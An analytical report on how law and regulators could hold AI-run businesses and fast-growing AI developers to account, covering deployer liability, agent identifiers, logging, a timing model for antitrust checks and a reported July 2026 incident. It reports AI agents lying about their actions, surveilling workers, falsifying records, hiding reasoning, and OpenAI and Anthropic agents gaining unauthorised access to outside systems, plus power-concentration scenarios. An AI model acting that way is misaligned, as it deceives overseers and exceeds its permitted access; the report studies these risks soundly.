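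Unlike both examples, an AI agent with its own digital wallet could decide who received the money and refuse everyone else, which is much closer to ownership than anything the Tornado Cash programs did. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an owner. If no human or company was behind it, a sanctions official might be able to identify the money but have nobody to put on the sanctions list.

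Older property law helps somewhat, because it lets courts act against property without naming its owner, as when they seize a ship over an unpaid debt or cash that police connect to drug sales. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, adds that the law already has ways to reassign abandoned property when nobody can trace its owner, although AI systems that copy themselves and earn their own money would complicate them. The practical difficulty is seizing the assets. Banks and most companies that issue dollar-backed digital tokens will obey a court order, but nobody can seize bitcoin without the key to the wallet.

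### The businesses that AI agents already run

The AI-run businesses of 2025 and 2026 have been much easier to trace. The best-known ones belong to Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents behave in the real world. In 2025 it installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. It has since opened a shop in the same city and a café in Stockholm, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

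The shop, Andon Market, opened in spring 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. But Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reported that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, and that its founders signed the lease. A worker or landlord with a complaint would therefore know whom to sue.

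AI-run businesses could easily draw complaints. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, watched employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relates that an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. The café nevertheless passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The inspectors could apply ordinary workplace rules because an ordinary company ran the café, regardless of who or what made the decisions.

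These trials can't show how well the law would work against an owner who wanted to hide. Andon Labs publicises its experiments and has accepted responsibility for the staff. Its café and shop are also physical places that an inspector can visit and a landlord can lock. An online business that rents computing power and pays freelancers would be harder to inspect or shut down.

### Making the deployer liable

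The simplest remedy is to hold whoever deploys an AI agent responsible for what it does. Courts can already do much of this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

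This gives injured people someone to sue and gives deployers a reason to supervise their agents. But a company's owners usually risk only the money they put in. Suppose a company with $10,000 in assets deploys an agent that does $5 million of damage. The company is liable for all of it but can pay only 0.2 percent. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum reserve, as many countries do for cars and banks, though they would still need to know that the company existed.

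### Identifying agents and building in the law

Agent identifiers would help people trace an agent while it is still acting. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that each running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier linked to information that others could check before dealing with that copy. A bank might then refuse instructions from any agent without a verified owner.

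Identifiers would work best where an AI agent needs something from a business that checks for them. They would do little about a person who runs a freely available model on private hardware and deals with people who don't ask for an identifier. An identifier linked to an anonymous company also wouldn't reveal who is behind it, a weakness that company registers share.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge demands them, and that the law should impose duties on agents without giving them rights. This would be valuable where no human could be found or punished. It requires reliable training methods, which developers don't yet have, and a way for outsiders to check that the training worked.

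### Legal personhood and bans on it

Some scholars would hold AI systems, or the organisations they run, legally responsible in their own right. Brensing (2026), in *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*, argues that autonomous systems produce harms that the law can't satisfactorily attribute to a developer, operator or user. He proposes limited personhood through a two-tier company structure, with the AI system confined to a set purpose.

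Arbel and his co-authors (2026) propose the A-corp, a company that humans own but AI systems run. It would connect each action to a human owner. When agents copy themselves, split up tasks and share memory, it may also be hard to say which AI system acted, and the A-corp is meant to deal with this too. It would own the computing power and other resources that its AI systems need, which would give them a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Each company should therefore settle into a lasting organisation that responds to fines much as a profit-seeking firm does.

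That answers the objection that nobody can punish software only if the AI systems have stable goals and need the company's money to achieve them. An agent that could get computing power elsewhere might let the company go bankrupt. Human owners could also use personhood to shift blame onto the AI-run company.

*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, opposes legal personhood for AI and argues that courts and legislators should treat AI as a tool that people administer. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

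Such bans keep humans responsible when they use AI as a tool. They don't obviously affect the arrangement that worried LoPucki, because the company is already a legal person and the software only makes its decisions. A ban on AI control of companies would address that arrangement more directly, but it would have to define control. A rule would be very easy to satisfy if it counted a nominally in-charge chief executive as the decision-maker even when she approved every recommendation within seconds.

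Deployer liability looks like the best starting point, since it needs the fewest new institutions and already works for companies such as Andon Labs. It would be more effective if owners had to identify themselves and carry insurance. Legal personhood for AI systems would make more sense if they held substantial assets with no traceable owner, but there is little sign of that yet.

### Whether AI agents are easier to inspect than people

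An AI-run company might in some ways be easier to investigate than a human one. A computer can record every message an agent receives, every tool it uses and every payment it makes, whereas human executives can make an agreement in person and leave no record. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues recommend activity logs alongside identifiers and real-time monitoring. Investigators can also rerun a copy of an agent under slightly different conditions, as Tran and Yu did with their pricing agents.

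American law would help investigators, because a company has no right to withhold its records on the ground that they might incriminate it. A court could therefore demand an AI-run company's logs even if they amounted to a transcript of its decision-making, whereas a human chief executive can refuse to testify.

The usefulness of a record depends first on who writes it. Lichtenberg reports that during a trial with Fortune's staff, an Andon Labs agent called Vendo lost track of its orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. Those notes would have misled an investigator who relied on them, whereas the supplier's invoices would have been correct. Logs are most trustworthy when a system outside the agent's control creates them and the agent can't edit them.

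An agent's written reasoning is less reliable than the record of its actions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. Logs might therefore prove that an agent cut off a competitor's supplies, but not why. A court that needed proof of intention would then have to infer it from the agent's behaviour, as courts often do with people.

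Somebody also has to read the logs. A hundred agents each writing 50 words a second would produce 432 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take 3,600 people. In practice, investigators would search for particular events or use other AI systems to do the reading, in which case they would need a reason to trust those systems.

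The remaining condition is that the law must require logs, ensure they are kept long enough and give investigators the power to demand them. The EU's AI Act includes duties to log the activity of high-risk systems automatically and to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so those duties could cover an agent like Luna when it chose between job applicants, but normally not when it negotiated with suppliers or set prices. If a company ran its agents on its own computers in a country that didn't cooperate, investigators might not get the logs.

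## Whether the checks would act in time

Knowing who runs an AI-run entity helps a court only if the court can still make them obey. Every check on power must likewise take effect before the actor is strong enough to ignore it, so the time available depends on how quickly the actor is growing.

### A simple timing model

Suppose an actor's power doubles every d years. A check starts when the actor controls a share T of the relevant resources, such as a country's money, computing power and political support, and it constrains the actor L years later. It can succeed if the actor's share is still below a ceiling C by then. The ceiling depends on counterpower, the resources others could bring against the actor if they acted together.

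By the time the check takes effect, the actor's share has grown to T × 2^(L/d). This has to be less than C, so the check works only if

L < d × log₂(C/T).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the trigger and the ceiling. If T is 1 percent and C is 30 percent, the actor has to grow thirtyfold, which takes about 4.9 doublings. The table shows how much time this leaves, and how much less if the check doesn't start until 10 percent.

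| Doubling time | Time from 1% to 30% | Time from 10% to 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 24.5 years | 7.9 years |
| 2 years | 9.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 9.5 months |
| 3 months | 1.2 years | 4.8 months |

The five US monopolization cases that ended in a remedy took an average of 5.1 years from suit to order. For a suit that began when the actor was at 1 percent, an order after 5.1 years would come early enough if the actor doubled every two years, slightly late if it doubled every year, and far too late if it doubled every six months. Merger reviews and emergency orders take days or months, so they could come early enough even if the actor doubled every three months.

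The comparison makes antitrust look faster than it is, because nobody files a monopolization suit against a company for controlling 1 percent of a country's resources. The government waits until a company dominates some market, and often longer, as it did with Google.

Slow checks have sometimes acted in time. The courts could take decades and still break up Standard Oil because the industry it dominated was a small part of the American economy. They could not have taken so long with a company whose share of the whole economy kept doubling.

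Raising the ceiling C from 30 to 60 percent gives the check only one more doubling time to act, which is five years for a slow actor and six months for a fast one. Starting the check at 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent adds the same amount of time.

The formula assumes that power doubles at a constant rate, which few actors sustain for long. Accelerating growth leaves much less time for the checks to act. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the actor would get from 1 to 30 percent in under two years. The ceiling can also fall, since a rising company may win over officials or buy the rivals who would have opposed it. However, a pending case may slow a company down before any order is issued, as the IBM case perhaps did. The formula also treats power as a single quantity, although a company might be indispensable to an army while having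 little influence over voters.

### How fast one AI developer is growing

Nobody can measure power directly, but revenue is a rough guide. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, so its revenue doubled about every 3.3 months on average. Growth slowed sharply toward the end of that period, though. Nolan reports that revenue grew about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, so the doubling time rose from about 2.3 months to 5.4.

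Growth may have slowed further within the third quarter. Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites an estimate by the financial blog ZeroHedge that revenue grew by only 3.4 to 6.6 percent a month in August and September, which would mean a doubling time of 11 to 21 months. The estimate is rough because it depends on how Anthropic calculated an earlier annualised figure. With the trigger at 1 percent and the ceiling at 30, a doubling time of 5.4 months leaves 2.2 years between them, while one of 21 months leaves about eight and a half.

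Revenue can overstate or understate a company's power. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, so it passes much of that revenue straight to the companies that supply its computing power. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but they probably also made more customers depend on its models.

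Measured against the world's resources, the company is also still far below the 1 percent in the example. At $17 billion a quarter, its yearly revenue would be less than 0.06 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Its share of the money and expertise available for shaping American AI policy is much larger, and nobody has a good way to combine the two shares into one measure.

### Speed and confusion

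Most people, including most of today's rich and powerful, would lose out if power became extremely concentrated. When 80,000 Hours raised the objection that they would presumably stop it, Hadshar gave two main reasons why they might fail.

One reason the checks might act too late is that a developer could gain power suddenly. If AI systems took over the work of building better AI systems, a developer might pull ahead while legislators and courts were still working out what had happened. In the formula, this corresponds to a short doubling time.

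The other is confusion, which delays the trigger. Hadshar expects it to be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals powerful people are making in private. Even well-connected people might not be able to tell ordinary collusion among business leaders from a change that will permanently end their own influence. They will also have other things to worry about, such as war, unemployment or whether AI systems deserve rights. And many of them will own shares, so they may be getting very rich while it happens.

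Hadshar thinks confusion matters most if AI develops fairly slowly, because it takes time to turn an advantage in information into power. She accepts that institutions would probably respond in time if the world kept changing at its present speed, but she doesn't expect the pace to stay the same. If AI stopped improving now, she would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range.

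Her argument therefore depends heavily on a forecast that AI will eventually do most human work. The worry about confusion depends less on a forecast. Reporters and watchdogs have closely followed the AI industry's revenue and much of its political spending, so the public is not especially confused about those. It knows much less about what developers' unreleased models can do, which is where a developer's lead would first appear.

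### Rivals who have to unite

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, is about the same race but focuses on rivals. It compares an actor's power, and how fast it is growing, with other actors' combined counterpower and readiness to unite. An actor reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before the others can recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out.

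An example shows why readiness to unite matters so much. Suppose one developer controls 20 percent of the relevant resources and sixteen other actors control 5 percent each. Any five of them have more than the developer. If the developer's share then doubles to 40 percent, the others have 3.75 percent each, and it takes eleven of them to outweigh it. The others' combined share has fallen by only a quarter, but they need a coalition more than twice as large, and a coalition of eleven is slow to form.

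The essay's historical examples are Napoleon, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which all expanded faster than their enemies could coordinate and lost once their expansion slowed. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually fought on the same side despite their hostility. These cases illustrate the point reasonably well, but the causes are hard to separate. Napoleon defeated several coalitions before one beat him, and that one won after he had destroyed much of his own army in Russia. Coalitions may also have caused some of the slowdowns that supposedly allowed them to form.

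Invasion is also an unusually clear threat. Rivals have less reason to unite against a company that grows by selling useful products, and some may have reasons not to. For example, Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic in AI, but both have also invested in it and sell it computing power.

The essay treats Anthropic's growth as an early sign that escape velocity is possible. It reports that Amodei thought annual revenue of a trillion dollars might be one or two years away. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would reach that in about 21 months. At the pace ZeroHedge estimated for August and September, it would take three and a half to seven years. The essay also cites Anthropic's success in its disputes with the government, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk.

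A commenter on the essay raised a more worrying possibility, that copies of one company's AI might cooperate with each other much better than AI systems from different companies do. Organisations have usually become harder to coordinate as they grew, which limited their size. If the commenter is right, the leading developer could keep the advantages of size without the usual coordination problems, while a coalition of its rivals would still have to get different systems and owners to work together.

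### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines a more extreme possibility, that one actor might come to produce nearly everything. Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and growth might speed up as the economy got larger.

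In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that output Y at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller one has reached only 100, and the larger one's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent. No real economy would follow this formula for long, since the formula eventually predicts infinite output, but it shows how a modest lead could widen without any misconduct.

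The leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it started with more than half of world output. Otherwise the other countries could trade with each other as a larger bloc and outgrow it. 80,000 Hours notes that no country now has more than about a quarter, though Davidson thinks it plausible that a lead in AI could take the United States past half. The leading country would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Davidson is much less sure that it could.

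Davidson thinks a single company could do the same but probably won't. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. He puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimated that AI able to do all human work would, at least at first, let physical capital double about once a year. At that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

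That is longer than most antitrust cases take. Davidson has since added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves its own software a great deal. His scenario still requires the company to keep the government from intervening throughout, although he thinks the government would have very strong national-security reasons to intervene. The scenario therefore describes what could happen if the checks failed, but gives little evidence about whether they would.

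### Bottlenecks and competitors

Anthropic's accounts show some of what slows a fast-growing developer. It blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity it reserved years ahead. To get cheaper capacity it has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, so it needs continued growth and investors' confidence to meet those commitments. It also depends on chip makers, power companies and the counties that approve data centres, any of which can slow it down without proving wrongdoing.

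These bottlenecks may not last. A developer that owned its data centres and used AI to design chips and run factories would need fewer suppliers. But building all that would take years and be hard to hide.

Competitors are another check on a developer's power. Zhao reports that Meta, Google and Chinese developers have been offering capable models at deep discounts, and that the price of using Anthropic's has fallen to a record low. Some of the competing models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that followers catch up within months. Davidson also expects copying to be difficult to prevent, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American developers will want to sell their AI to manufacturers in Germany, for example, and the new machines will then be located there.

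The spread of technology is probably the best reason to doubt that one company will outgrow the rest. But Hadshar points out that even if several developers stayed level with each other, their executives together could have far too much power.

### Enforcers with AI

Officials could use AI to shorten the lag. Large antitrust cases require a lot of reading, and an AI system could sort through the twelve thousand pages of the Standard Oil record in minutes. It could also watch for unreported acquisitions or trace donations through several committees, so the checks would start sooner.

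But much of the delay has other causes. In the Google search case, 3.8 years passed between the complaint and the ruling on liability, and another 1.1 before Judge Mehta decided on remedies. If AI had halved the time before the liability ruling and changed nothing else, the remedies decision would still have come about 3.0 years after the complaint, longer than the 2.5 years in the six-month example. Courts would also have to shorten the time they allow for evidence, hearings and appeals, but a defendant that may lose part of its business needs a fair chance to answer.

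The companies will have AI too. Hadshar expects AI to help everyone understand the world better, but to help the powerful most, since they have more data and computing power and can keep their best models to themselves. A defendant could also use AI to produce more motions and expert reports than officials could answer. If one developer were far ahead, officials might need its own models to examine it. Hadshar worries about the same problem for armies, which might find that only their supplier's AI systems were capable enough to check the ones it supplied.

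### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how quickly institutions now respond to an AI developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the break-in to about 11 July.

| Event | Date | Days since the break-in began | Days since OpenAI's admission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
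| Hugging Face reports an intrusion | 16 July | 5 | – |
| OpenAI says its agents were responsible | 21 July | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI and METR publish reports | 26 August | 46 | 36 |
| The FTC's investigation becomes public | 30 September | 81 | 71 |
| The EU's technology chief describes its first requests for information | 9 October | 90 | 80 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 128 | 118 |

OpenAI itself responded fastest. A security alert on 19 July led it to stop the tests, and by the next day it had connected its agents with the break-in. It then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. But in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how important that finding was, so even a company with complete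 access to its own records can miss an early warning.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the first independent account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* what they learned from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR has no power to order anything and needed OpenAI's permission to enter. According to The Decoder, it has since argued for independent investigations of such incidents, beginning with narrow ones that would establish the basic facts sooner.

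The 71 days to the FTC's announcement don't really measure how quickly it responded. Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, cites a senior official who said the agency had opened its investigation before the incident. The official also said the investigation had begun "a few weeks ago", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement because the break-in was in July. At the end of September, the FTC was still drafting the formal demands that could make executives testify.

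The EU already had a law in place, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce those models' risks. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic was also involved, because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies first supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

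By 6 December, 138 days after the admission, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion if it sells $50 billion a year. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

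California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later. He accuses the company of testing models without proper safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, so he didn't have to wait for a law on AI. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

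The complaint also contains some evidence for Hadshar's worry about confusion. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant. That is a very small sum for OpenAI, but the court might count far more violations. It could also make OpenAI surrender profits and change how it tests models, which would matter much more.

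Four months from admission to lawsuit is quick. An actor that doubled every six months would have grown by a little over half in that time. But a lawsuit is only a request for a constraint, and if the case took three more years, the same actor would double six times. The incident was also unusually easy to respond to, because there was a victim and OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. A developer that became too powerful by selling good products would cause no such incident.

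### Ways to act sooner

Regulators can shorten the lag by restraining a company before the case is over. The European Commission can order interim measures if a company has probably broken competition law and waiting could do serious and irreparable damage. In October 2019 it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying parts of its contracts with customers, less than four months after opening the case. This was its first such order in 18 years. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority made Meta suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. It had begun examining the terms about a month earlier.

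However, interim orders are only as sound as the evidence available early in a case. In December 1997, Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer makers to take its browser with Windows 95. An appeals court overturned the order six months later, partly because Microsoft hadn't received proper notice.

Legislatures can save time by imposing duties in advance, as they did with the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, because officials then have to prove only that a company broke a rule. But writing the rules can take years, which offsets some of the saving. Legislatures also have to guess what the rules should cover, and the AI Act's exemption for research may turn out to be a mistake.

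Automatic thresholds also remove the time officials spend deciding whether to act. American banking law has used them since 1991. If a bank's capital falls below certain ratios, regulators must restrict the bank, and if its capital almost disappears, they must normally close it within 90 days. Yet in 2011 the US Government Accountability Office found that these rules hadn't prevented heavy losses after the financial crisis, largely because capital falls only after a bank has been in trouble for some time. A threshold based on an AI developer's revenue might have the same weakness, since the developer's models could become much more capable before customers paid for them.

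The AI Act uses an earlier signal. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. Officials can easily check whether a model passed this threshold if they can see the computing records, but the threshold becomes a worse guide to risk as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

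Merger notification is perhaps the best-designed of these tools, because the company has to wait while officials review the deal, so a lag of several months does little damage. Governments could require a similar wait for other steps that leave a record, such as very large purchases of computing power or licensing deals like Nvidia's with Groq. They couldn't easily do this for ordinary sales, because a developer can't ask permission for each new customer.

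### The cost of acting wrongly

Acting sooner means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose that early action prevents harm H if an actor really is dangerous and does damage W if it isn't. If officials think the chance of danger is p, acting early is worthwhile when p × H > (1 − p) × W, or

p > W / (W + H).

If the harm prevented is nine times the damage from a mistake, officials should act whenever they think the chance of danger is above 10 percent. If it is three times the damage, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

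A flagged company is usually unlikely to be dangerous, because few companies become dangerously powerful. Suppose 200 companies cross an automatic threshold and two of them are dangerous. A test that catches both and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will flag about twelve companies in total, so only one flagged company in six is dangerous. That chance is high enough to justify action if the harm prevented would be nine times the damage caused by acting, but not if it would be three times.

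Nobody knows H or W for an AI developer, so the formula can't settle individual cases, but it does suggest matching the strength of a measure to the evidence. A mistaken break-up is hard to reverse, whereas asking a company for information does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. In the year to September 2023, for example, companies notified US officials of about 1,800 deals and officials demanded detailed information about 37 of them, so nearly all the others had to wait only about a month.

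Temporary measures can also be expensive for companies. The export order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's new models offline for most customers for over two weeks. A company that later wins its case may get no compensation, since American courts don't require the federal government to post a bond when it asks for a preliminary injunction. Letting officials act faster also makes it easier for them to punish a company for its politics before a judge can review their reasons.

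Fixed thresholds are safer in that respect, because officials don't choose the targets. For example, a rule could pause acquisitions by any developer that controlled more than a certain share of the world's AI computing power until officials had reviewed its position. A mistaken pause would delay some of the developer's deals, but the developer could still serve its customers.
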